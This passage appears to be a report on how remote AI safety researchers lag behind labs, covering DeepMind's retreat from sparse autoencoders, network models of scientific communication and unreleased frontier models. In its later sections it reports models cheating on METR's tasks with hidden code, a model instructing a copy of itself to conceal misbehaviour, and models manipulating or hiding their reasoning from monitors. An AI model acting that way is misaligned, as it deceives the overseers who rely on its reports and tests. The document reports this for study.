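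The dense probes scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kind. But they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

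One possible cause was that DeepMind had trained the SAEs on ordinary documents rather than conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probes. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activity, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs, so the SAEs seemed to be losing useful information.

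The SAEs did help with cleaning the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which also helped the dense probes, and they might have looked less impressive without the fixes.

### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. They also cited public work on other tasks, including negative results from Farrell and colleagues on making models forget particular knowledge and from Wu and colleagues on steering what models say. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting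 biological misuse when they used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt.

The broadest of the parallel studies was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They used 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page, to test what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five standard methods. For each task, they chose the best standard method on one set of data and measured its accuracy on another, then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. They made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

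*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern of promising results that disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline. For example, most of their probes used only the last token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. When they let SAE probes use the whole text, the share of tasks on which these probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline use the whole text too.

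This study wasn't independent of DeepMind's. Kantamneni and Engels did the work in Nanda's group at MATS, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both the paper and the DeepMind report. Counting the two studies as independent findings would be the same mistake Lucía could make with three researchers who had read the same draft. But the tasks and data were mostly different, so the second study still adds evidence.

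DeepMind's conclusion was narrower than the write-up's title suggests. The team stopped giving priority to fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and guessed that the field had put too much effort into it. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring why a model behaves strangely. They also named research on the flaws of SAEs that they would like others to do.

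### Who knew, and when

The dates below come mostly from the forum posts listed on Nanda's profile.

| Date | What anyone could learn |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2024 | Kantamneni and Engels post early, mostly encouraging results on SAE probes |
| December 2024 | Nanda assesses the evidence on SAEs in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference |
| 6 February 2025 | Nanda tells people applying to work with him at MATS that he is less excited about SAEs than before |
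| 23 February 2025 | Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues submit the paper with their negative results |
| 24 February 2025 | A DeepMind job advert mentions the team's change of priorities |
| 3 March 2025 | Kantamneni and Engels explain in a post why their results have become more negative |
| 26 March 2025 | DeepMind's team publishes its results and reasons |

There is no public record of when DeepMind's team first saw its results or made its decision. Google DeepMind said in the job advert that the team had "recently de-prioritised" SAE research because of disappointing results, so both had happened by the time the advert was posted, unless someone edited it afterwards. The full explanation came 30 days after the advert and 48 days after Nanda's message to applicants.

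This evidence suggests that the public learned of the decision within weeks, though outsiders can't determine when it was made. The team may have known for months before February, but nothing published shows that it did. If the lag was about one month, the formula's 4% fits this case better than its 21%.

It is even less clear what the team's contacts knew, and when. The abstract for the December talk listed the biggest problems with SAEs as a topic, so people who heard the talk then could have learned of Nanda's doubts before the applicants did. Kantamneni and Engels knew their own results before they published them, and Nanda had suggested one of the checks that undermined an early success. Neither fact shows when they heard about DeepMind's decision.

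A remote researcher could have read all the posts on the day they appeared, but only if they knew where to look. The sentence in the job advert appears in an answer about how much autonomy a new employee would have. Lucía would probably have missed it unless she wanted the job, whereas someone who sat near Tom in the office might well have been applying.

A disagreement stayed private for longer. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought people had been choosing poor tasks for testing whether interpretability was useful. After DeepMind's report came out, he said in a public exchange on X that he should probably write about this publicly instead of leaving his thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". So before March 2025, some of DeepMind's peers could have known both that the evidence was turning against SAEs and why a respected colleague distrusted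 that kind of evidence. Lucía would probably not have come across Marks's objection until that exchange, which he also copied to the forum.

Some of the evidence had long been public but had drawn little notice. One reader of the report recalled a 2023 MATS project which found that linear probes classified very well, but mostly because they picked up coincidences in the data. The results had appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and a researcher in Berkeley could have missed that figure as easily as someone in Montevideo.

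Getting news quickly could also mislead researchers. The encouraging post of November 2024 gave anyone who read it that day a good reason to start a project on SAE probes, but someone who first looked into the subject the following April would have found the same authors' retraction of their main conclusion.

### How other researchers reacted

Many people took away a simpler message than the one the team had published. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga described people telling him that SAEs didn't work and implying that he should do something else. He called this an overcorrection. He thought DeepMind's announcement was the turning point, though other evidence had been accumulating. Another paper had reported that the usual pipeline for interpreting SAE features seemed to work about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones,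 and Lee Sharkey's group had already given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons.

Nanda partly agreed that the report had been misread. In summer 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often wrongly taken him to mean that SAEs were terrible. He also thought the field had "corrected a fair bit". His own team kept moving in the same direction. By December he had described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* a general move towards problems on which researchers can check their progress with today's models.

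None of this shows how many outsiders dropped a project, or whether those who did were later glad they had. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a field review, provides the closest figure. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on SAEs and related methods. The entry lists both DeepMind's report and agarriga's reply among the critiques, so it was written after them. The estimate is rough and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, but it does show that not everyone left.

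Several readers doubted that the experiments were a fair test. One argued that a linear probe trained on clean, labelled data is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that humans have defined. But the model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that found it would score worse than the probe, even though it revealed more about the model. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request.

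A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made the related point that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the standard methods. Kantamneni and Engels had tested every task at the same layer of the model, but some concepts may be easier to read at another layer. Other concepts may combine too many basic features for a probe limited to a few features to capture. Another participant conceded that the choice of layer probably favoured the standard methods, but doubted that it made much difference.

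Marks went further and thought the results were more informative about interpretability in general than about SAEs. If an ordinary classifier can do a job, people have less need for any interpretability tool for that job. Nanda replied that his view rested on many failures, not this experiment alone. He could have accepted SAE probes that came close to the linear ones, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. Still, both thought SAEs were good for generating hypotheses, and Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's thinking should revise their views substantially.

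### Anthropic kept going

Hub researchers led both the investment in SAEs and the retreat from them. Anthropic and DeepMind trained some of the largest SAEs, and MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, supplied many of the young researchers who worked on them. For one public release, DeepMind used about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The people who made these decisions had the best information in the field, and some of them later concluded that they had invested too much. A remote researcher who was too far behind to take part would have avoided that overinvestment by accident.

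More recent news also complicates that story. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour in Anthropic's models. They were working on a practical problem with ordinary SAEs, which produce a separate set of active features for each token. If 50 features are active on each token of a 500-token answer, someone has to interpret 25,000 activations, many of which concern only grammar.

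Their turn-averaged SAE averages the model's internal activity over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, either the user's or the model's, and learns to reconstruct that average. In the same example, a person would have about 50 activations to read for the whole answer.

Der and colleagues compared the two kinds of SAE on a public model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one of each kind on activity from the model's middle layer, using a large collection of chats. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the conversation would want to know. Features of this quality also appeared in turns 150 times longer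 than the training average.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the two methods. It had to identify one turn out of ten from that turn's features, and was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often revealed a particular word or phrase. When it judged which set of features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

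Anthropic published this as an early result and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It compares one kind of SAE with another, so it doesn't address DeepMind's complaint that much simpler tools often do better. But it shows that a leading lab still thought SAEs were worth improving 15 months after another had turned to other work.

DeepMind and Anthropic may have wanted different things from SAEs. DeepMind knew what it was looking for and had thousands of labelled examples, which suits a linear probe, but an auditor reading a strange conversation doesn't know what to look for. Nanda gave the example of an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and several teams competed to find it. A team that could use SAEs won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

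### When fewer connections help

Some philosophers of science have argued that a community can do better when news travels less freely. Kevin Zollman made the best-known version of this argument in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a computer model he adapted from economics.

In the model, researchers choose between two methods. Everyone knows that the old one succeeds half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. Each round, every researcher uses the method they think is better, runs a fixed number of trials and shares the results with the people they are connected to. Everyone then updates their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

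Suppose the new method succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. After *s* successes and *f* failures, a researcher multiplies the odds that it is better by (0.55/0.45)^(*s* − *f*). In one unlucky round, everyone's combined results might show four more failures than successes, which makes the multiplier about 0.45. Any researcher who started less than 69% confident in the new method then goes back to the old one. For example, a researcher who started at 60% falls to 40%.

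If all the researchers are connected to each other, they all see the same unlucky results. If everyone's confidence in the new method falls below 50%, nobody tries it again. The old method's success rate is already known, so they learn nothing about the new method by continuing to use the old one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

If the same researchers are arranged in a ring, each hears from only two others. Some of them will have seen better results than the group as a whole and will carry on with the new method. If the method is better, their neighbours gradually return to it after seeing their later successes. In Zollman's simulations, rings settled on the better method more often than fully connected groups did, but they took longer.

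In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman illustrated the danger with research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right. The paper also showed that either sparse communication or strong initial convictions can protect a good idea. Combining the two is harmful because stubborn people who hear little may never agree.

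*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), a reply by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tested the model over a much wider range of settings. It found that sparse networks were more reliable only when learning was hard, with a small group, few trials in each round and two methods that were almost equally good. In other settings, fully connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

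The reason is that large samples rarely give misleading results, so there is little for reduced communication to protect against. A method that succeeds 55% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26% of experiments with ten trials, but in fewer than 0.1% of those with a thousand. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that cutting communication is poor general advice, especially when nobody can tell which settings match a real field.

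Interpretability could plausibly belong in the hard range. It has perhaps a few hundred researchers, each experiment takes months, and researchers disagree about what would count as success. But this is a guess based on those similarities, and the model leaves out much of what happened with SAEs. Researchers in the model share complete results, whereas people told agarriga only their verdict.

Zollman's 2007 model also fits the retreat from SAEs better than the craze for them. In the model, people who overrate a new method keep testing it and so discover their mistake, as DeepMind's team eventually did. A mistake lasts only if nearly everyone abandons a good method too early.

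### Whether distance protects judgement

This research gives some support to the idea that remote researchers are useful because they are out of touch. If Lucía hadn't heard that SAEs were out of fashion, she might have kept testing them and found a use that DeepMind missed.

But a remote researcher isn't much like a member of Zollman's ring. Members of the ring hear from different people, and their neighbours see their results at once, whereas Lucía reads the same forums and papers as everyone else, only later. If she was six months behind in March 2025, she was following the hub's opinions of September 2024, when enthusiasm for SAEs was high, so her judgement was no more independent than Tom's. And if she did find a new use for SAEs, it would help the field only if someone noticed, which is less likely for a researcher with no contacts.

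The people who kept SAE research going were well informed. Marks knew the negative results in detail and disputed what they showed. agarriga had heard the arguments and still thought SAEs were the best attempt yet at finding a model's concepts. Zollman's later paper allows for this, since conviction can preserve a variety of approaches even when everyone knows the same results. Funders could also pay a few people to continue with an unpopular method, which would preserve that variety more reliably than counting on remote researchers to miss the news.

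Lucía would have gained most from DeepMind's reasons in building her lie detector. She has a known target and can collect examples of true and false answers, so she would have learned from the report to try a linear probe first. She might still have kept an SAE for checking her data. Nanda has suggested that the model could be honest but confidently wrong in 30% of the examples in such a dataset, and that SAEs might help to reveal this. She wouldn't have known to check for this if she had heard only that SAEs don't work.

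## How unreleased models distort outside judgements of the frontier

Suppose Lucía builds her lie detector from a linear probe. It works on the best model she can download, and she publishes the result without knowing that such detectors fail on the unreleased model at Maya's lab. Lucía reports her evidence correctly, but her readers will overestimate how well lie detection works on frontier models, the most capable models that exist.

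### What staff and testers see first

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. Anthropic decided not to release it to the general public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's testers also used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

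Outsiders learned of the model a month later, by accident. Anthropic had left a draft blog post about it in a publicly searchable data store, and Fortune (2026) reported this on 26 March. The company told Fortune that it was testing the model with a small group of customers, and that this was standard practice across the industry. On 7 April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

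Access to Mythos Preview had little to do with living in a hub. A security engineer at JPMorganChase in New York may have been using it in March, when Tom, in Berkeley, couldn't. But the engineer wouldn't have been allowed to test a lie detector on it for him, because Anthropic's terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

Outside evaluators may get information that early customers don't. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

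### Three models and their dates

The table gives the earliest dates that the companies, evaluators or press have made public for three models of 2026.

| Model | First known use by staff or testers | First public disclosure | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, by Anthropic's staff | 26 March, through the leak | None, but selected organisations had access by 7 April |
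| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before 26 June, by METR | By 26 June | Selected partners from 26 June, with general release planned for the following weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August, by OpenAI's staff | By 7 August | Selected organisations from 3 September, with paying users to follow within days |

The waits between the first two columns are minimums, since company staff must have tried each model before the first use known to outsiders. Only Anthropic has given an exact starting date. Its staff had Mythos Preview for 30 days before the leak revealed that the model existed, and 42 days before the official announcement.

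Governments can also learn about a model before the public does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. It then limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirmed at launch that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI acknowledged that such a model could also take harmful, unauthorised actions before release, during internal development, and it had paused some of Astra's training.

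Some outsiders, including the design company Canva, tried Astra before it launched. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Canva's head of AI products praising the model's performance on the company's internal systems. Such remarks give other outsiders a little evidence, but a company has no reason to quote disappointed testers in its launch publicity.

### How far behind an outsider's picture is

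Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). An outsider who sees models *L* months late is looking at the level from *t* − *L*, so the outsider's picture is too low by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*) ÷ 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*) = 2^(*L*/*T*)

If *T* is four months, a two-month lag makes outside estimates of the frontier too low by a factor of about 1.4, and a six-month lag by a factor of about 2.8.

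Much of the argument about *T* concerns the time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, at about 12 hours, and that of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by Opus 4.6 in March therefore underestimated the horizon of its best model by a factor of at least 1.3. With a four-month doubling time, the formula also gives about 1.3 for the 42 days between internal use and the announcement. The match is partly luck, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with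 its current tasks, so the true gap could be much larger.

Progress comes in jumps, but the formula treats it as smooth. Just after a release, a lab may have nothing much better in-house, and outsiders are nearly up to date. Once staff get the next model, outsiders suddenly fall behind.

The lag also depends on what an outsider is waiting for. Lucía could read about Mythos Preview in Fortune 30 days after Anthropic's staff got the model, and in Anthropic's own documents after 42 days. METR added its measurement on 8 May, after 73 days, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lucía still could not try the model herself.

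### Why people disagree about the doubling time

In January, METR (2026) published doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking tasks separately, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate of 4.7 months, down from eight months in November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm.

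| Source of the doubling time | *T* | Error from a two-month lag | Error from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
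| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |

The difference between the estimates hardly matters for someone two months behind, but someone six months behind could be off by a factor of two to four.

The four-month figure also has less independent support than it seems. AISI noted that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four with Mythos Preview included, but that is a reanalysis of METR's data. Anthropic's examples of progress also appear to rest largely on METR's measurements. The two estimates for hacking come from separate tests, and both give somewhat longer doubling times.

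METR's estimates depend heavily on which tasks it includes. When it expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new collection has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

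The choice of curve matters too. METR assumes that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* this is always 50%. Setting it to 80% instead gives a length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so if *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. Two organisations can therefore report very different horizons for the same model without disagreeing.

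This curve can give odd results. When METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its scores had improved. The original failures on a few very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it predicted more success on long tasks. Leaving out tasks available online cut the same model's horizon by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of them. In March METR also corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so its 89-day figure from January is probably a little too short.

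METR found that most reasonable changes to the method left its time horizon estimates within the published margins of error, which are often a factor of two in either direction. A two-month lag is therefore a smaller problem than the difficulty of measuring any model. Even someone at a lab who has used the newest model all week may not know its time horizon to within a factor of two.

AISI also reached the limits of its tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than its February trend predicted, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had capped how much text each model could process per task, because without the cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

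None of these factors measures how dangerous a model is or how badly an outsider's research will go. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. A time horizon 2.8 times as long could make no difference to one safety method but cause another to fail.

### Safety methods that meet a stronger model

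One of Anthropic's experiments shows how a method can fail to carry over. It tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem people may face if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Scores were expected to fall between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that scored 75% would have recovered three-quarters of the gap.

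Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But according to Anthropic, the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". An outsider with access only to small models might have got the same 97% and published it in good faith. Anthropic could find the problem because it had larger models to test.

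Tests can also become unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. A researcher who had designed a similar test around an older model that cheated less would have had little warning that cheating could determine the result.

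Even people with early access can end up judging an old version. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved further along in development, with the same public name. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before and which it solved in three of ten attempts.

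Lucía has a further problem because her detector reads a model's internal activity. Paying for ChatGPT would let her send questions to Astra but not look inside it. She needs a model whose maker has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so she will still lag behind on this project after OpenAI releases Astra. She could test her detector on several generations of downloadable models. If it did worse on each new generation, that would be better evidence about the frontier than a single good score, though a trend across weaker models might not continue in stronger ones.

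Her older models may also be good enough, since many questions about how language models work don't require the best current model. Maya's lab may even use methods that outsiders developed on small models. The harm comes mainly from claims such as "this method is sufficient", which depend on what the newest models can do.

### Whether insiders are better calibrated

People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true. Nobody seems to have published scores for forecasts of AI progress broken down by whether the forecaster worked at a lab or lived in a hub. The best evidence on insiders' judgement is indirect, and it shows mistakes in both directions.

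In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower, even though the respondents had the most direct evidence about the model.

Anthropic has also admitted that oversights, which it found late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, had put it at risk of the opposite mistake, underestimating what its models could do. It concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't yet dramatically speed up AI research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

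Public data can mislead forecasters badly. *Think Fast* measured how well models do on tasks when they can't write out their reasoning first. It used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that models' time horizon without written reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028. Its estimate for the end of the decade was 30 minutes. OpenAI released Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, put the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes.

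Late access explains little of that miss. The forecast implied that the horizon would double roughly once a year, and at that rate, five-month-old data would understate it by a factor of only about 1.3. The larger error was expecting the old trend to continue. OpenAI's staff could presumably see the jump while developing Astra, but this doesn't show they would have forecast it in April. AISI had also tested unreleased models, and its February trend was still too slow for the next two models.

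An outsider can allow for a predictable lag. If Lucía thinks the labs are one to six months ahead of what she can see, and that *T* is about four months, she can multiply the best public horizon by 1.2 to 2.8. A public figure of 12 hours then becomes about 14 to 34 hours. With this wide range, she could be better calibrated than a lab employee who gives a narrow one, but her adjustment doesn't account for a jump that only the staff have noticed.

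There are also reasons to discount insiders' opinions somewhat. People who expect AI to advance quickly are probably more likely to join a lab. Many employees own shares in their lab, which gives them a reason to believe in rapid progress, although a team hoping to release a model may prefer to believe that the model's dangerous abilities are modest. And the opinions of 130 colleagues who use the same model and discuss it with each other aren't independent.

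It seems sensible to trust lab staff more than outsiders about what an unreleased model did last week, especially when the staff describe a particular test. Their predictions for three years from now depend much more on assumptions that outsiders can also examine, and there is no good evidence that lab staff make better predictions than outsiders do.

### What system cards and evaluators reveal

The system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't making generally available. Lucía could read it on the same day as Tom. It describes the model's test results and examples of its bad behaviour, including some from early versions that only staff had used. For someone without contacts, a document like this is probably the best source on a model they can't try.

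But a reader who can't use the model can't check the results, and the company chooses what to include. Anthropic also says it increasingly relies on subjective impressions to judge what models can do, because the newest models do so well on many of its scored tests.

Cards can change after publication. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the next day, partly to match the latest findings of an outside group that had tested the model. In a later card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a newer model, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text, so copies saved before the change contain the wrong description.

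Independent evaluations give outsiders a second opinion, but METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR said that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, and that it understood the review to concern only confidential material. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

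Readers also had to take part of METR's reasoning on trust. Its own measurement had failed, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Tom may know people at METR, but their agreement with OpenAI prevents them from privately telling him much more than Lucía can read.

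METR's public list of time horizons is also incomplete. A measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes it only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. As of May, the list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR told readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. An outsider who took the highest number on the list as the frontier could miss more capable models that had already been released.

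Evaluators who work inside a lab could follow a model through training and internal use, and could warn outsiders weeks before a system card appeared. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might have become safer or learned to avoid detection. METR said that the usual pre-release tests can't show which, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

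Whether any such warning reaches Lucía depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI honour the editorial independence they endorsed in September. If the evaluators can publish promptly, she will learn as much from them in Montevideo as Tom does in Berkeley. Reporting only to the lab would let a few more people know about the next model, but not Lucía or Tom.

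## Public agendas, field reviews and research updates

Lucía can learn about new models from system cards and evaluators' reports, but these don't cover who else is building lie detectors, what those people plan to try next or what they have given up on. Three kinds of public writing cover some of this. In a research agenda, a team explains which problems it plans to work on and why. Field reviews list who is working on which agenda, and research updates are short notes on results too small or too uncertain for a paper. Lucía can read all of them for free in Montevideo on the day they appear, if she knows where to look and has the time.

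### Agendas and lists of open problems

At the end of 2025, Arb Research, a research consultancy, looked for each big lab's public alignment agenda as part of its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It named one document for Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It linked to four for Anthropic and called one of them "an old vague view". It wrote "None" for OpenAI and Meta.

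Funders publish something similar when they invite applications. Arb also lists a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which paid for the review, and the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AISI. Independent researchers may be able to get funding for work on these topics.

International groups and academics publish broader lists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeared in July and is at least the second edition, since Arb listed a Singapore Consensus the year before. Its headings range from secure infrastructure for evaluations to the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it sorts the priorities by policy area for governments. A list this broad can reassure Lucía that her subject belongs to the field, but it is less likely to help her choose between two experiments.

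*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026) goes through each stage of managing a risk, from planning to mitigation, and identifies who is best placed to solve each open problem. It also separates problems that are open because scientists disagree from those that are open because AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management. More lists could include such labels, which an outsider can use to skip problems that only a lab or a regulator could solve.

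Lists of priorities can also make duplication worse. If a respected lab publishes its ten favourite problems, everyone without contacts may pick from them, and in the earlier model, teams covered far fewer problems when they all favoured the same ten. A public record of who had started on each problem would prevent some of this, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, and teams that fear being scooped wouldn't want to be listed.

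### Whether OpenAI has an agenda now

OpenAI used to be more explicit about its plans. In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), it said it would push existing alignment ideas as far as possible, document how they succeed or fail, and share the research openly when that was safe. Its later *How we think about safety and alignment* is a "current snapshot" of guiding principles, which is less useful to someone looking for a project.

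Two more documents have appeared since Arb's review. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside researchers and named priority areas, including robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods and the oversight of AI agents, but not specific problems within them. *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), is much more informative. It explains what worries him about alignment and what OpenAI is doing about it.

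Pachocki's main concern is whether a model will keep to good values in situations unlike those in its training. One of OpenAI's methods rewards a model for behaving well while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Another method builds on the well-behaved characters that a model has absorbed from human writing. If later training pushes the model hard towards difficult objectives, it can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to serve them.

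No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, so OpenAI has to monitor its models' behavior. It has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, but Pachocki writes that the company's own tests show this becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without putting any reasoning into words. OpenAI is therefore also working on monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity.

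Lucía's lie detector is a monitor of that kind. She learns from one public essay that a frontier lab is working close to her subject, and why, which is more than she could have learned from any job advert. She doesn't learn which designs OpenAI has tried. Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor partly because of "some important advancements", but he doesn't describe them.

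Whether OpenAI still lacks an agenda depends on how strictly the word is defined. The essay states problems, reasons and a main bet, which satisfies a loose definition. But it doesn't list open problems, indicate what would count as solving them, or identify which parts outsiders should take on. Elsewhere, OpenAI has suggested a rough division of labour in which labs do the alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and independent researchers explore new ideas. That is sensible but too general to plan a year around. A fuller agenda may have appeared since. The three newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November were about other things, but that is only weak evidence that none has.

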